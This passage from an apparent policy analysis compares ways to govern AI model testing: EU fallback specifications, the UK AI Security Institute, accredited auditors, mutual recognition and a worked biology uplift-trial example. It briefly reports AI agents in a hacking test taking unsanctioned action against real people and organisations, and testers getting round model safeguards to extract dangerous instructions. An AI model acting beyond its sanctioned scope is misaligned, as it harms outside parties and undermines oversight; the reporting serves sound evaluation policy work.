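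The NSA now leads the classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. It has a less obvious motive to weaken that test than it had to weaken encryption, but because the agency itself breaks into computer systems, it may still have mixed interests in models that can do the same. Outsiders found the flaws in Dual_EC because they could read the algorithm, but they cannot read the AI benchmark, so it is more important that any reviewers with security clearances are independent of the NSA.

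The Visiting Committee wanted NIST to have enough experts of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST would need the same independent expertise for AI, where its evaluation centre already tests models for dangerous capabilities. But NIST as a whole lost more than 700 positions between January 2025 and early 2026.

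## Can the state set the deadline while experts write the test?

A government can set a deadline and decide how much risk it will accept without knowing how to test a model. Congress did this for furniture in the STURDY Act, when the experts already had most of a test. For many AI risks, nobody has a test yet, so lawmakers also need a plan for what happens if the experts are late. The table shows four designs that governments use or researchers have proposed.

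| Design | Who sets the goal | Who writes the method | Who tests | If the experts are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fallback (EU) | EU legislators | A standards committee, or the Commission if the committee fails | Usually the developer | The Commission can write the text itself |
| Practice from a technical institute (UK) | Government, in general terms | The institute, with developers | The institute and developers | Nothing; there is no deadline |
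| Accredited testers (US proposals) | Congress or the security agencies | The accrediting body or the agencies | Approved firms or research centres | A model may come out before anyone has tested it |
| Mutual recognition | Each government | Several countries' institutes together | An institute or laboratory in one country | Each country runs its own test |

### A fallback text from the Commission

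Common specifications are technical requirements that the European Commission adopts itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. According to KAN's *Omnibus packages*, the Commission wants them so that companies have legal certainty even if the standards bodies fail to deliver. (KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, has criticised the idea.)

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A company that departs from the specification has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission can adopt a common specification only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate one.

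CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk systems. That looks like sufficient grounds for the Commission to act, but the EU postponed the duties instead. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested a standard by October 2026, so it had no failed request to act on.

The objection that a fallback makes committee members less willing to compromise is right about members who expect to prefer the Commission's version. Others would probably rather settle than lose control of the text. Suppose a company would spend €4 million a year to meet the committee's draft standard. If it expects the Commission's version to cost €3 million a year, it gains by letting the committee fail, but if it expects €6 million, it will want the committee to finish.

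Postponing the law gives companies a much stronger reason to stall, because the hypothetical company then spends nothing. A common specification should give them more reason to agree than postponement does, provided they believe the Commission can write one. That is doubtful for frontier models, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in the summer.

The Commission could save work by borrowing an existing standard, but the text may be under copyright. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes the copyright question as unresolved. It also warns of fragmentation and uncertainty if the EU extends the fallback to more laws before reforming the whole standards system. The European Parliament's summary of proposed rules for electrical equipment describes the fallback as a last resort for an urgent concern. Parliament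 could send the Commission a detailed objection, but the Commission would decide whether to change anything.

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed the wider reform, a new law on European standards. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would set clearer deadlines, allow more use of outside specifications and interim texts, confirm common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", and let other standards organisations help with urgent or highly specialised subjects.

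Interim texts could save the most time. The public draft of EN 18286 came out about a year before the Commission cited the final standard. Companies could have relied on the draft in the meantime, though they might have had to redo some tests if the committee changed it. Help from other organisations may matter more for frontier models, since few members of a general AI committee have tested one for dangerous abilities.

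The proposal also includes free access to standards written under EU law and stronger duties to involve small companies, academics and civil society. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe and expects open source communities to benefit. But the small-business federation SMEUnited warns in *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a piece it sponsored on EUbusiness, that the proposal could reduce small companies' role in standards work to supporting EU legislation.

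Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Its target of four years on average would be more useful for cement standards than for frontier AI standards. If the Commission began preparing a request in January 2027, the standard would be ready around January 2031.

### An institute that writes first and asks for no powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for three years without being a regulator. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the practices it considers most urgent and offers to develop them with companies and other partners. The results "could later inform formal technical standards", but AISI says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

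This resembles NIST's zero drafts, but AISI's plan goes beyond tests of finished models because AISI thinks risks emerge while developers are still building the models. The Hugging Face attack was an example.

Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for powers that AISI had not requested. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

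Recent events support the committee's position on access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked frontier developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The interruption resulted from a third party's intervention, not from a dispute between AISI and the developers.

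An exchange in the House of Lords also offers some evidence on the second point. A member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, including flaws that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic released the model "regardless". The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. This is weaker evidence than the 17 days because it is unclear from the member's question whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws by the time of release.

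A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it would not fully solve the September problem. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. If the US government told a company to withhold a model and the British government required the company to share it, the company might launch later in Britain. Companies might also share less through informal arrangements once the law defined the minimum.

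More access would also create more work for AISI's own security team. In an incident report on its blog, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Any law that sends the most dangerous models to a public tester should therefore also set containment rules for the tester.

The committee and AISI mostly disagree about who should hold power, since both leave the technical work to experts. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. For example, AISI could report that a model raises a novice's chance of success by eight percentage points, and ministers would decide whether that increase is acceptable.

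The government has not committed itself. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed ten more voluntary principles in December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on UK–US relations, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

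### Who pays the tester?

A small public institute cannot test every model, so several proposals rely on outside testers. Today a developer usually chooses its own tester, so a firm that finds too many problems may worry about losing its next contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from participating developers, and assign an auditor to each audit. Suppose one of five accredited firms is known to be lenient. That firm gets most of the work if developers choose their auditors, but only about a fifth if the clearinghouse assigns audits at random, so being lenient brings it no extra business.

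The scheme's weak point is that developers choose whether to join. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and if enough developers find the auditors too strict, they can leave and the auditors will lose their fees. As a partial remedy, Jake Taylor, who set up what is now CAISSI, suggests in Tech Policy Press that federal agencies buy only AI systems with published evidence of how they were tested. The FIPS 140 programme built its market this way. A company that doesn't sell to the government could still ignore the scheme.

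The Federation favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse that accredits those auditors would also be under federal oversight, so a government that wanted friendlier audits could put pressure on it.

Accreditation does not give a tester access. Taylor writes that the original US team "had neither the funding nor the access" to work inside the leading laboratories, although more than 200 organisations had joined the consortium around it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that the laboratories fund an industry standards body and volunteer models for it to test up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions that need to be measured.

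The Federation of American Scientists' second proposal uses no money from developers. The Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, for the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

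The centres would not depend on OpenAI or Google, but they would depend on the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. After Dual_EC, that conflict of interest matters. A centre whose main sponsor was a civilian agency would be a more convincing check on the NSA, if it had the necessary clearances. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost. A month's delay could use up the government's whole 30-day access period.

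Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK's AISI should help set the requirements and that the UK Accreditation Service should certify the firms that meet them. This would keep AISI from judging its own customers. A shared tool would help new firms get started, and several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open source software. But an accreditor needs an agreed method to check a firm against. For a biology trial, the obvious candidate is NIST's SP 2400-801, which is only a draft.

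### Accepting another country's result

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results without repeating the test. Governments do this for many ordinary laboratory tests. For AI, it could keep developers from having to repeat the same expensive trial for each country, and governments from competing for the same few testers.

The governments would not have to agree on a pass mark. If AISI measured an uplift of eight points, a country with a limit of ten could allow the model and a country with a limit of five could block it, both using the same result. They would, however, have to share:

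- a definition of the harm and of who counts as a novice
- the tasks, time limits and rules for judging success
- the exact model version, and which safeguards were on
- enough of the raw data to check the analysis
- evidence that the tester is competent
- news of later changes to the model

Two institutes could check each other's competence by testing the same model, but they should expect some disagreement. With 400 people in each group, chance alone could easily make their estimates differ by up to eight points.

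The closest partners have so far tested models together instead of accepting each other's results. According to UK AISI, the British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. AISI also signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, and the UK issued a joint statement with Germany in June. The White House's request in September suggests that the United States still wanted its own reviews finished first.

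Secrecy is a large part of the problem. In 2024 UK AISI argued that state testers can draw on special expertise and information about national security risks. That information is hard to share with a foreign government, because a list of the laboratory steps that worry British officials would also help an attacker.

China does not belong to the institutes' international network, but Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an obvious partner. The two sides could start modestly with a refusal test or a public hacking benchmark on an open-weight model, because each could download the same model and check the other's results. Tests for dangerous biological capabilities would probably come last.

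### One biology test by three routes

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model helps a novice with dangerous biology. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models have crossed weapons-related thresholds in their developers' own safety frameworks, so the question is practical. The test for this is an uplift trial with a harmless stand-in task.

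The third route below is hypothetical. It combines a legal duty and a deadline with an institute's method and accredited testers.

| Step | Chinese route | Consensus route | Mixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | TC260, guided by the CAC; SAC approves any national standard | A national body proposes it; ISO and IEC members vote | The legislature |
| Write the method | A TC260 drafting group | A working group of national experts | A public institute, after public comment |
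| Set the limit | TC260, probably after consulting regulators | Most likely each developer | Ministers, under the law |
| Run the trial | The developer, perhaps with a state laboratory | The developer or its contractor | An accredited tester chosen by a clearinghouse |
| Act on the result | The cyberspace regulator withholds the filing number | Nobody, unless a law or contract uses the standard | A regulator delays release or requires safeguards |
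| Likely failure | The risk never gets on the list, or officials cannot check the trial | Too few experts, then no limit | Too few testers |
| If the method is late | Filing continues without it | Nothing changes | The institute's latest draft applies |

The Chinese route is strongest at its last step, because a company that fails the evaluation cannot launch its chatbot. But the list of risks still omits biological weapons. If TC260 took up the subject in January 2027 and worked as fast as it did on chatbots, it could publish a technical document by September. A provincial office could then read the company's report but could hardly repeat a trial with hundreds of volunteers. The rule would also not cover models that the company used only internally.

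The consensus route would probably produce the most carefully argued method. If NIST finished SP 2400-801 in the summer of 2027 and ANSI proposed it to SC 42 in August, the vote would end in November, and even the fast track would take until about May 2029. At least five countries would have to supply experts. The standard would specify how to measure uplift, but most likely not how much uplift is too much. Under SB 53, a large developer in California could choose whether to bind itself to the standard.

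The mixed route lets voters see the hardest choice, which is who bears the burden of proof when a result is uncertain. Suppose the legal limit is five points, and a trial with 400 people in each group estimates an uplift of ten points, with a confidence interval from 4 to 16. The model passes if the regulator has to prove that uplift exceeds five points, but fails if the developer has to prove that it doesn't. Biologists and statisticians cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on whether society would rather risk delaying a safe model or releasing a dangerous one.

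Experts can tell the legislature how large a trial each rule would require. Suppose a model gives no help, and 20% of participants succeed both with and without it. The tester would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the model's uplift is below five percentage points. A legislature that puts the burden of proof on developers should know that it is asking for trials of about 2,000 volunteers.

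A queue for trials would soon form. If each trial took three months and the accredited testers could run four at once, they could finish 16 a year. If developers released 60 relevant models a year, 44 would have to wait. The institute would need a quicker first stage, such as automated questions and attacks by a few experts, to clear models that are plainly too weak to help. If that stage cleared 45 of the 60, the testers could run full trials on the remaining 15. A poor first stage could clear a dangerous model, so the testers should also run full trials on a few of the cleared models, chosen at random.

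Open-weight models need stricter testing because the developer cannot recall them after release. In October 2026 UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. A trial of the original model could therefore understate what people later do with it. The tester should try to undo the model's safeguards before the trial begins.

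The law also needs to say what happens if the tester misses the deadline. If the model may launch anyway, a developer can gain by delaying access, but if it must wait, the regulator has little reason to hurry. A workable compromise might be to count the days only from when the developer provides full access, and to allow a limited release with the biology safeguards on if the trial runs past the deadline. Open-weight models should have to wait for the trial to finish, because a limited release would not work for them.
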